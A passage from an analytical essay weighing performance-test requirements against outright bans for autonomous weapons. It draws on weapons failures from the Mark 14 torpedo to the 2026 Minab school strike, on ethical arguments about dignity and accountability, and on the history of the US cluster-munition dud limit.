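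The September guidebook recommends a related method, task-based certification, in which officials approve a system only for particular tasks. Each envelope then needs its own evidence. If testers spread 3,000 error-free trials evenly over ten kinds of terrain, they can show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for that mix, but only below about 1 in 100 for any single terrain. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each terrain would take about 30,000 trials. Conditions inside an envelope can also change after officials approve it. If fishing boats return to that stretch of sea, the error rate climbs even if the drone stays in its approved area.

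Staged fielding gathers the missing evidence during the war. A brigade could start by letting the drone propose targets while an operator decides on every attack, and record what the drone would have done alone. At 300 proposed attacks a month, the brigade would have about 3,000 results in ten months, from real terrain and against a real enemy. Every Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times already leaves the final strike decision to an operator, as this approach requires.

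Results from the front are the most realistic available, but someone has to check whether each proposed target was what the drone took it for, and the wreck may be behind enemy lines. If the brigade treats the operator's decision as the right answer, it will record mistakes that the operator and the drone both make as successes. The results also reflect an enemy trying to defeat a drone with an operator. Once the brigade removes the operator, that enemy has a reason to try something else, so the first months of independent attacks become another trial, this time on people. If the true rate of false engagements were exactly the limit of 1 in 1,000, the brigade should expect about three in the first 3,000 attacks.

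## What weapons failures show about testing

Five American weapons failures between 1941 and 2026 suggest when better testing would have saved lives and when a rule requiring human approval would have. The sample is biased because it excludes bad weapons that testing stopped before they were used in war, such as the Sergeant York, which the Pentagon cancelled after poor trials.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

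The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the country entered the Second World War. Its designers wanted it to pass under a ship and explode when a magnetic sensor detected the hull, with a contact exploder as backup. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), a Navy history, describes four serious flaws. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, the magnetic exploder often went off early, the contact exploder often failed on a square hit, and some torpedoes ran in circles, endangering the submarine that fired them.

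Some of these flaws hid others. When captains set their torpedoes to run shallower, more exploded early or failed to explode. In April 1943, the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded too soon and caused only light damage to one ship. When the Navy turned off the magnetic exploders that June, the faults in the contact exploder became obvious.

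Before the war, the Navy had never fired a production torpedo of this generation at a real target. It used exercise torpedoes with a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. The Navy tested the magnetic exploder live only once, in 1926, when it fired two torpedoes with an early version at an old submarine and one exploded, according to World War II Database's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so few officers wanted to destroy one in a test.

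The depth tests failed because the recorder engineers used to check the torpedo's depth had almost the same error as the torpedo, according to a technical history from the Naval Submarine League. The torpedo's depth control relied on the water pressure at its skin. Water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure near the tail, so the steering gear acted as if the torpedo were too shallow and took it deeper. The recorder also measured water pressure, at a spot where the flow lowered it by almost the same amount, so it showed the right depth when the torpedo was running too deep. Submariners in Australia finally got an independent measurement in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through fishing nets, and found an error of about 11 feet.

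The contact exploder had worked well in a torpedo traveling at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 traveled at 46.3 knots, which nearly doubled the forces on impact, enough to bend the pins that guided the firing mechanism. The Navy confirmed the fault by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, a test it could have run before the war.

A human approval rule would have made no difference, because a captain already ordered every shot. The captains were the first to notice the problem, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed their aim. The bureau's own testers had found signs in October 1941 that the torpedo ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands at the time. The captains badly wanted torpedoes that worked, but the people who controlled the testing also wanted to save money and defend their design.

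### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner climbing away from the airport, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending toward the ship. The captain had only a few minutes to decide and approved the launch.

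The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, so a test of the radar and computers alone would probably have found nothing wrong. But the large screens in the ship's combat center didn't show altitude, so crew members had to read it from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing. A trial that put a crew through a gun battle while civilian aircraft flew overhead might have shown how easily people under stress could get this wrong.

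The shootdown met any ordinary requirement for human approval, since the captain knew he was authorizing an attack on an aircraft. A system that fired based on its own data might have spared the airliner, because the data showed the plane climbing, or it might have made some other mistake.

### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. An Army battery of Patriot air defense missiles was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an error in how the system's computer calculated time.

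The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Just as one-third has no exact decimal form, 0.1 has no exact binary form. The computer cut it off to fit its 24-bit registers, which made it too small by about one part in a million (2^−20). Each tick therefore lost about 0.00000009537 seconds, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours:

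100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds

At about 3,750 miles per hour, the audit's figure for a Scud's speed, the missile would travel roughly 575 meters in that time. The audit's table gives 687 meters, which implies a faster missile. The radar looked for the missile only in a small window around its predicted position, and either distance was enough to put the missile outside that window.

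| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the window had moved so far that the battery could no longer track a Scud.

The Patriot's rounding error should have been harmless on its own. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so errors in the two pulse times cancel if they are nearly equal. But Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that programmers adapting the software to fast missiles had added a more accurate time conversion and used it in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one. The upgrade had made a trivial error fatal, which is a good argument for retesting after software changes.

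The Army could have run 3,000 perfect trials with a freshly started battery and missed this flaw, whereas one trial of a battery that had been running for more than a day would probably have found it. But the designers had expected the battery to be used against Soviet aircraft in Europe and moved every few hours. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war.

GAO also found that on February 11, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials prepared a software fix but didn't calculate when the system would stop working, because they assumed nobody ran a battery long enough for that to happen. On February 21, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Restarting the battery, which took at most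 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

A rule requiring human approval could not have helped, because the battery never proposed a shot. A limit on false engagements would not have exposed the problem either.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These mistakes were two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage.

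The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success but also found serious problems. The system that identified friendly aircraft by their replies to a coded radio signal "performed very poorly". Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy missiles.

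The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 flights, but there were so few real missiles in the sky that nearly one engagement in five killed or endangered friendly aircrew. To show with 95% confidence that the shootdown rate per flight is lower than it was in the war, testers would need about 61,000 flights without a shootdown, roughly one and a half times the number flown in the war.

Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that an operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among all kinds of aircraft, so the Army initially told units not to use that mode. After apparent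 successes against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

The Patriot system misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. After that shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but an available launcher fired automatically. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

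Hawley's earlier report and the board's summary describe the F/A-18 simply as misclassified. The difference between a misclassified aircraft and a false track matters to testers, because they could show the software thousands of real aircraft without learning how it reacts to a target that isn't there. False tracks were apparently common. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a television reporter's finding that they appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion.

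### What earlier tests had found

A series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's attention to the system's human operators. Warnings about the problem didn't reach crew training, and the developers didn't fully fix it. They assumed crews would catch the software's mistakes, but nobody tested that assumption. The Army also gave crews less training after 1991 and put inexperienced soldiers in important positions. It drilled crews in fixed routines and taught them to trust the system without question.

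In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything". Hawley has an obvious interest in a story that proves him right, and he describes some supposed close calls in 1991 as anecdotal. But the Defense Science Board independently reported that the identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed it.

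Other critics thought the Army had done too little testing. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the newest Patriot interceptor had undergone only four operational tests. That criticism and Hawley's account can both be true, because even a few tests can expose a serious problem.

More testing can't do much if an army keeps fielding a system after seeing it fail. The strongest evidence that test results weren't enough comes from after the war. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems. Hawley, who took part, saw similar friendly-fire incidents far too often. He writes that the request to release the software still contained the usual assurances and mostly ignored the failures involving operators. In 2017 he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow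 the script.

A requirement for separate approval of each shot would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the officer who gave the order didn't intend to fire. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), the Army later added this safeguard in a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's consent before the system attacks. The requirement might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew with a few seconds to decide and orders to trust the computer would probably have approved the shot.

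The value of human approval also depends on what a person has to do to give it. Hawley says that a legal requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defense, because developers thought they met it by putting somebody at the controls. The statute he cites covers strategic defenses against ballistic missiles early in their flight, so it may never have applied to the Patriot. But he is still right that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

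After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This made the Patriot much less useful, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission, but no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. A human approval rule had therefore lasted about 14 years without an ethical argument, because the Air Force wanted to protect its aircraft. Soldiers' self-interest can support a limit on autonomy as well as a testing standard.

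### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, write that an initial US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. In June the US President said he didn't think they were.

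Investigators sent their findings to the US military's Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In July a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, and Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by November 26. The public explanation therefore depends on press reports, many of which cite unnamed officials.

The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the school's site, once part of the military base, was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the analyst's note went unseen because the US military's computer systems weren't connected, according to The Decoder. The targeting platform also had built-in warnings to recheck old intelligence, but sources told CNN that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before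 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Accounts differ on how much to blame the AI. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and proposes targets, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) overstates the AI's role in its headline, since the Bloomberg investigation it summarizes also blamed outdated images, bad intelligence and staff cuts. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September.

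These accounts may partly agree. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its database lists the building as a naval facility. Staff who trust the recommendation have less reason to check the database.

A test of Maven's object recognition would not have covered this failure, because even perfect recognition would not have corrected an old record. Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Military Times cites from a 2024 report. The warnings might also have passed a test, since CNN reports that they appeared and staff ignored them.

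Testers would have had to include the staff, the databases and the pace of a real war to catch the problem. They could have planted 100 outdated records among 1,000 proposed targets and counted how many of the outdated ones the staff approved. It is not publicly known whether anyone ran such a test on Maven.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. If so, a rule requiring only human approval would not have saved the school. A stricter rule might have, by forbidding approval until somebody had checked a recent image of the target. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets that day. If each check took an hour, doing them all would have taken 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts, a large but feasible number for the Pentagon.

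### Different failures need different rules

Live trials before fielding would have helped the most with the Mark 14. Tests had already found the faults in the Patriot used in 2003, so the Army needed a rule that blocked automatic mode until it had fixed them. At Dhahran, a limit on how long a battery could run without a restart would have been enough. The table lists each flaw separately because some weapons had several.

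| Flaw | Why testing didn't prevent it | Would human approval have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 14: faulty exploders | No adequate test | No, captains ordered every shot |
| Patriot, 2003: reliance on crews to catch software errors | No test of that assumption | Not reliably, since it depends on the same crews |
| Mark 14: running too deep | Testers knew of part of the error but didn't warn the submarine commands | No |
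| Patriot, 2003: misclassification and poor identification | The Army knew the test results but left the faults in place | Probably for the F/A-18, perhaps not for the Tornado |
| Patriot, 1991: clock drift | Outside what was tested: the battery ran far longer than expected | No, the battery never proposed a shot |
| *Vincennes*: crew misread correct data | Outside a test of the equipment alone | No, the captain approved the shot |
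| Minab: outdated target record | Outside any test of the software alone | Not without a fresh check of the target |

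## What a performance test leaves out of an ethical prohibition

Many people would still object to a weapon that had none of the faults of the Mark 14 or the Patriot. The last premise of the argument for test requirements is that passing the test secures whatever the prohibition protected. Whether that is true depends on why people wanted the prohibition. Most of the case for banning autonomous weapons rests on four reasons, and only one of them, the worry about mistakes, can be written as a performance test.

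| Reason for a ban | What a performance test can measure | Effect of a more accurate weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians die by mistake | How often the weapon attacks the wrong target | The objection weakens |
| Killing by machine violates human dignity | Nothing relevant | No change |
| Nobody is responsible for the deaths | Whether the weapon met its limits, but not who should answer for a death | Fewer wrongful deaths, but still nobody to answer for them |
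| Governments go to war more easily | Nothing relevant | The objection gets stronger |

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that armies may use autonomous weapons under certain conditions, but they take Gallego's worry about easier wars seriously and leave it open. A ban on autonomous targeting would only partly address this worry, because remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger.

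### The contingency objection

Campaigners for a ban have mostly stressed the danger to civilians. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), want a ban too, but they think this emphasis is a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main case for a ban is that autonomous weapons can't tell civilians from combatants.
2. That inability depends on the technology, which could improve.
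3. If weapons learn to tell the two apart, the main case no longer applies to them.
4. It would still be wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if it killed only combatants.
5. The case for a ban should therefore rest on human dignity, which no technical advance can affect.

Their description of the campaign still fits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) first argues that the weapons have trouble recognizing civilians, and only then turns to accountability.

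The technology may improve more slowly than the argument suggests. Rosert and Sauer themselves think it unlikely that machines will match a commander's grasp of a battlefield, but their argument requires only that it be possible. The ICRC points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. Governments don't even agree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk.

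The argument depends mostly on the claim that killing by machine would still be wrong even if the machine killed only combatants. Without that claim, the argument shows only that the campaign's main reason could stop applying, which is true of any reason that depends on facts. For example, if a regulator bans a drug because it causes heart attacks, and chemists then remove that side effect, the ban should end.

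Rosert and Sauer also call dignity the more durable argument, nearly the opposite of the claim that test requirements last longer. They have a point, because a test requirement stays in force as weapons improve but allows the improved weapons. If every weapon on the market could pass, the rule would no longer affect which weapons armies field, so it wouldn't be durable in any useful sense. In practice, it would probably still stop some weapons, such as cheap copies and drones with a faulty software update.

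Whereas advocates of testing count on soldiers, advocates of a prohibition count on the public. They cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2013 and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war in 2018. But people give up nothing by opposing a weapon in a poll, and they might change their minds if their own army were losing.

### Arkin's case for letting the limit lapse

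Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army partly funded, thinks permission to use autonomous weapons should depend on how they perform. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he points out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, revenge, frustration or poor training, despite a century and a half of humanitarian law. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It also need not distort new information to fit expectations, a human failing that Arkin blames in part for the *Vincennes* shootdown.

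Arkin believes that if robots eventually obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them. He doesn't think they are ready. His prototype had run only in simulation, and he wanted robots confined to narrow missions alongside soldiers. Arkin (2015) supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the weapons can save civilians, and would accept a ban if they can't. In effect, he proposes a test requirement that judges robots against human soldiers.

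That pass mark could be low. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 2% of trial scenes. Under the zero-failure rule, a drone would need only 149 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that it does better, compared with 2,995 for the 1 in 1,000 limit. The pass mark would be even lower for an army with badly trained soldiers.

Simpson and Müller set a stricter standard. They borrow the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must achieve, and attach two conditions to it. The weapon must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technically feasible. A weapon that is safer for civilians than bad soldiers would therefore fail if engineers could reduce the risk further.

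Their standard also concerns the overall risk to civilians, which an error rate per attack doesn't measure. If soldiers make 1,000 attacks a month and 20 hit civilians, drones with a quarter of that error rate would hit civilians 50 times a month if they made 10,000 attacks. Cheap autonomous weapons could easily raise the number of attacks that much, so a lower error rate doesn't by itself establish Arkin's humanitarian case.

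*Crimes of dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, argues that accounts like Arkin's idealize autonomous weapons. It says autonomous killing dehumanizes the people who order it as well as the victims, because it makes killing routine and so weakens moral restraint. A machine has no anger that could lead it to kill in revenge, but it also can't hesitate when ordered to commit a massacre.

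### Dignity and the human decision

The dignity argument usually draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person as a mere object. The 2018 ICRC law blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn's view that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity. Rosert and Sauer argue that the machine reduces its victim to a data point without understanding what taking a life means. The argument applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians.

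Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012) that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force without a human judgment that it is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Neither an error rate nor proof that somebody pressed a button before each attack can show whether anyone made that judgment.

One reply, suggested in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), is that the people who design, program and deploy the weapons could do the moral reflection beforehand. This would satisfy someone who wants a human to have thought about the killing in general, but not Asaro, because a designer can't judge the case of a particular truck driver years in advance.

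Another reply is that armies already kill in ways that show no more respect. An artillery crew may fire at a grid reference without ever seeing the people there. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, defends a distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. He concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but still thinks it fails to respect the enemy. A response also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls the difference illusory. Somebody did choose the artillery crew's grid reference, whereas an autonomous weapon hits a particular truck that nobody chose, but it isn't obvious why that should matter so much to the people who die.

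Simpson and Müller add that ideas of disrespect depend partly on convention. They expect people to get used to killer robots, much as they got used to artillery. This weakens the claim that dignity is a permanent basis for a ban, because a change in public attitudes might undermine the dignity argument even though better technology can't. It doesn't show that the robots would be acceptable, since people can get used to terrible things.

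### Who answers for the deaths

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned, and had reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the blame instead:

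- The programmers built a machine that learns and makes its own choices, and may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets.
- The commander sent it into battle but didn't control what it chose to do.
- The machine can't suffer in a way that would count as punishment.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Passing an accuracy test wouldn't meet his requirement, because nobody would be responsible for the wrongful deaths that still occurred, even if they were very rare.

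Sparrow's argument applies to machines far more independent than the small attack drone. He compares the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that shells will go astray. A weapon can meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomy without having anything close to reasons of its own.

Simpson and Müller argue that the commander is still to blame even when the machine is very independent. Sparrow compares the robots to child soldiers, who make choices but can't fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller use the same comparison to argue that anyone who gives a weapon to somebody unfit to use it is responsible for the result. When the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa armed abducted children, its leader, Joseph Kony, was plainly responsible for the killings.

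Simpson and Müller show how to assign blame under a test requirement. Officials are at fault if they fail to set a proper limit, engineers if they build a weapon that doesn't meet it, and commanders if they use the weapon outside its approved conditions. But even when everyone has done their job, a drone that meets the 1 in 1,000 limit will still make some false engagements, and nobody is to blame for those. Simpson and Müller accept this gap, as people accept that a well-built bridge may collapse in a once-in-300-years flood.

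### If a weapon passed every test

Suppose the small attack drone passes every test anyone can devise. Whatever the mock enemy tries, it never attacks a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Under a test requirement, armies could then use it, and would only have to keep testing new versions and testing it in new conditions.

Sparrow's objection would be much weaker, because a commander could rely on the drone to attack only lawful targets and could fairly be held responsible for launching it. The dignity objection would be just as strong, and the worry about easier wars would grow.

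If soldiers hit civilians in 20 of every 1,000 attacks and an autonomous weapon doing the same job hit them less often, keeping the ban would mean that more civilians suffer for the sake of a human decision. Those civilians have dignity too. Rosert and Sauer call it unacceptable "under any circumstances" to delegate the decision to kill, so they would have to accept this additional harm. Most people who live near the fighting probably would not.

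But the drone's perfect score would not reflect the loss of a soldier's mercy. A soldier with a lawful shot at a sleeping enemy can decide not to take it, while a test would normally record a spared target as a miss. Engineers who wanted a high score would therefore build a drone that never spared anyone it could lawfully kill. That loss seems too small to outweigh 20 attacks on civilians. The better reason to keep some limit is that such a weapon would make war tempting. Requiring a legislature to approve its use would address that more directly than banning autonomous targeting.

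### If nobody could be held to account

Suppose an autonomous drone hits civilians in 5 of every 1,000 attacks, compared with 20 for soldiers, but nobody can be held responsible for those 5. Sparrow would forbid the drone, while Simpson and Müller would allow it if engineers couldn't get the rate any lower. A villager who had to choose before the war, without knowing whose house would be hit, would have good reason to prefer the drone.

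But the 5 might not stay at 5. Courts-martial and ruined careers give people a reason to prevent the next mistake. If nobody faces consequences when the drone kills a family, nobody has much reason to report that its error rate has doubled since the last software update. Accountability is owed to the dead, but it also helps keep performance at the level measured in testing.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a person of high enough rank accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The official who certifies the weapon would be an obvious candidate. Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish officers for choices they didn't control, but it is less unfair if the officer volunteered and the penalty is dismissal instead of prison. If no one volunteered, that would suggest the army lacks confidence in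 the weapon. An army could adopt this rule alongside a performance test, but no number of trials could replace it.

### What a ban misses and a test can catch

A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't apply when software recommends a target and a person approves it. The ICRC's 2026 paper explicitly excludes such tools. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues warn in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that a limit covering only fully autonomous weapons may still permit AI targeting systems that make human oversight very difficult. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 when he asked whether a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe is to blame for shooting at the wrong aircraft.

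An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer who receives an AI target recommendation from an allied force at 2:47 a.m., with a displayed confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to approve it, the legal adviser has 30 seconds to comment, and the officer has never met the people who compiled the intelligence. The article also discusses Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Reporters who spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers described staff approving its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called the published figures baseless and said its systems only assist human analysts.

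Both kinds of approval would satisfy a rule that a human must decide. Testers could check whether the approval catches mistakes by giving half of a group of officers the AI's recommendations and the other half only the underlying intelligence, then comparing how many wrong targets each half approves. If the officers with the AI approved more wrong targets, the tool would fail the test.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave out semi-autonomous ones. An operator might fire a homing missile at a tank, and the missile might lose the tank in smoke and lock on to an ambulance. The ban would not apply because the operator selected the target and the missile was not supposed to choose whom to kill. A limit on false engagements would still count the ambulance. A performance limit can cover any use of AI in targeting. So would the wording of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who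 wanted military use of the company's model kept to what it can "reliably and responsibly do".

### The Red Cross position

Of the ICRC's two proposed bans, the one on unpredictable weapons is more like a test. It requires users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", so they must understand its sensors, what it treats as a target and how it might fail. Using a weapon without that understanding would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC expects many weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, to fail to meet this requirement.

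The ICRC's rule sets a different standard from a low error rate. The drone that made one false engagement in 10,000 trials would pass the 1 in 1,000 limit, but it might still be illegal under the rule if its operators couldn't say why it attacks some vehicles and ignores others. Testers could check part of the operators' understanding by asking them to predict what the drone will do in 200 new scenes and comparing their predictions with what it does. The ICRC doesn't specify a pass mark.

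The proposed ban on targeting people has no exception for accurate weapons, but some of the reasons for it depend on accuracy. The 2026 paper argues mainly from law. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and the ICRC doubts that a general target profile could ever account for all the signs. If a machine learned to recognize those signs reliably, much of the legal case would no longer hold. The ban would still have a reason behind it, because the ICRC also considers such weapons ethically unacceptable. Having both grounds is a sensible answer to the contingency objection, although a government that cared only about the legal ground might then want to leave the treaty.

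The ICRC would still let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, within limits on time, area and the number of attacks, and only where no civilians are present. But tanks have crews, and a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted in the notes to ICRC (2021), acknowledges that the ethical concerns could also apply to military vehicles and buildings with people inside. Anyone who objects to machines deciding to kill should also object to an autonomous attack on a tank crew.

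The line makes more sense as a compromise with armies, which already use autonomous weapons mostly against objects and so would have to give up little. The ICRC's rules would allow the small attack drone to search for and attack tanks in an empty desert if its operators understood it well enough. They would not allow it to attack infantry anywhere, or ordinary trucks that the enemy was using to carry troops, because fleeing civilians drive the same kind of truck.

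## How test limits and bans have lasted for earlier weapons

Governments have tried both test requirements and prohibitions for cluster munitions and landmines, which can kill people long after a battle ends. The test requirements limited how many could stay dangerous, while the prohibitions applied whatever the weapons' failure rate.

### The 1% limit on duds

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill whoever disturbs them years later. These duds also slow an advance and endanger friendly troops, according to the Defense Science Board's *Munitions System Reliability* (2005). Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* (2005) reports that after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officers from field commanders to senior headquarters staff asked for a rocket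 with a single warhead instead of submunitions. The military therefore had its own reasons to want fewer duds, which is what a test would measure.

In January 2001, ten days before leaving office, Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that submunitions approved for full production in fiscal 2005 or later work at least 99% of the time. His memo did not apply to existing stocks, and the Pentagon later told Congress that new submunitions could receive waivers. The Defense Science Board called the 99% figure a "desired goal".

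The memo still changed what the military bought. *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter U.S.* (Cassanos, 2008) reports that manufacturers couldn't meet the standard, which left the United States almost unable to buy new cluster munitions for three years. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a guided rocket warhead because up to 5% of its submunitions were duds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019).

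In June 2008, three weeks after more than 100 countries agreed on the text of a ban on cluster munitions, Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the American limit from buying the weapons to using them. After 2018, American forces could use only those that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. Groves and Bromund (2011), in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, quote the policy's next sentence: "The 1% UXO [unexploded ordnance] limit will not be waived." The Defense Department's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) presented the policy as a viable alternative to a complete ban.

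Gates's wording left out submunitions that failed before arming, because it counted only duds left "after arming". Each service was also responsible for checking its own weapons, according to a leaked State Department cable, *Q&A On New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008).

The main obstacle was building a submunition that worked in mud, in trees and after years in storage. The M85, which Israel used in Lebanon, had an advertised dud rate of 1% and an actual rate of 10%, according to Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lecturer and campaigner for the ban whom Cassanos interviewed. The statistics were less of an obstacle, because testing for a 1% limit takes only about 300 trials without a dud and a common artillery shell holds 72 submunitions.

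Human Rights Watch noted that the Pentagon gave a dud rate of 3% for its most common artillery submunitions in 2004, while an Army study from 2000 had given 14%. The Defense Science Board found no system for measuring failure rates in combat. It calculated that one rocket launcher firing a full load of 7,728 submunitions would leave 77 duds even if the weapon met the 99% reliability standard.

On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before the limit was due to take full effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memo that removed the deadline. Commanders could keep using the old munitions until the military had enough reliable replacements, and the memo set no date for that. Shanahan cited the growing abilities of potential enemies and budgets that had "under-invested in replacement systems". *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that Pentagon officials told Human Rights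 Watch the deadline set in 2008 had been "an aspirational goal". Gates had said the limit would not be waived, but another official could remove it by replacing the memo.

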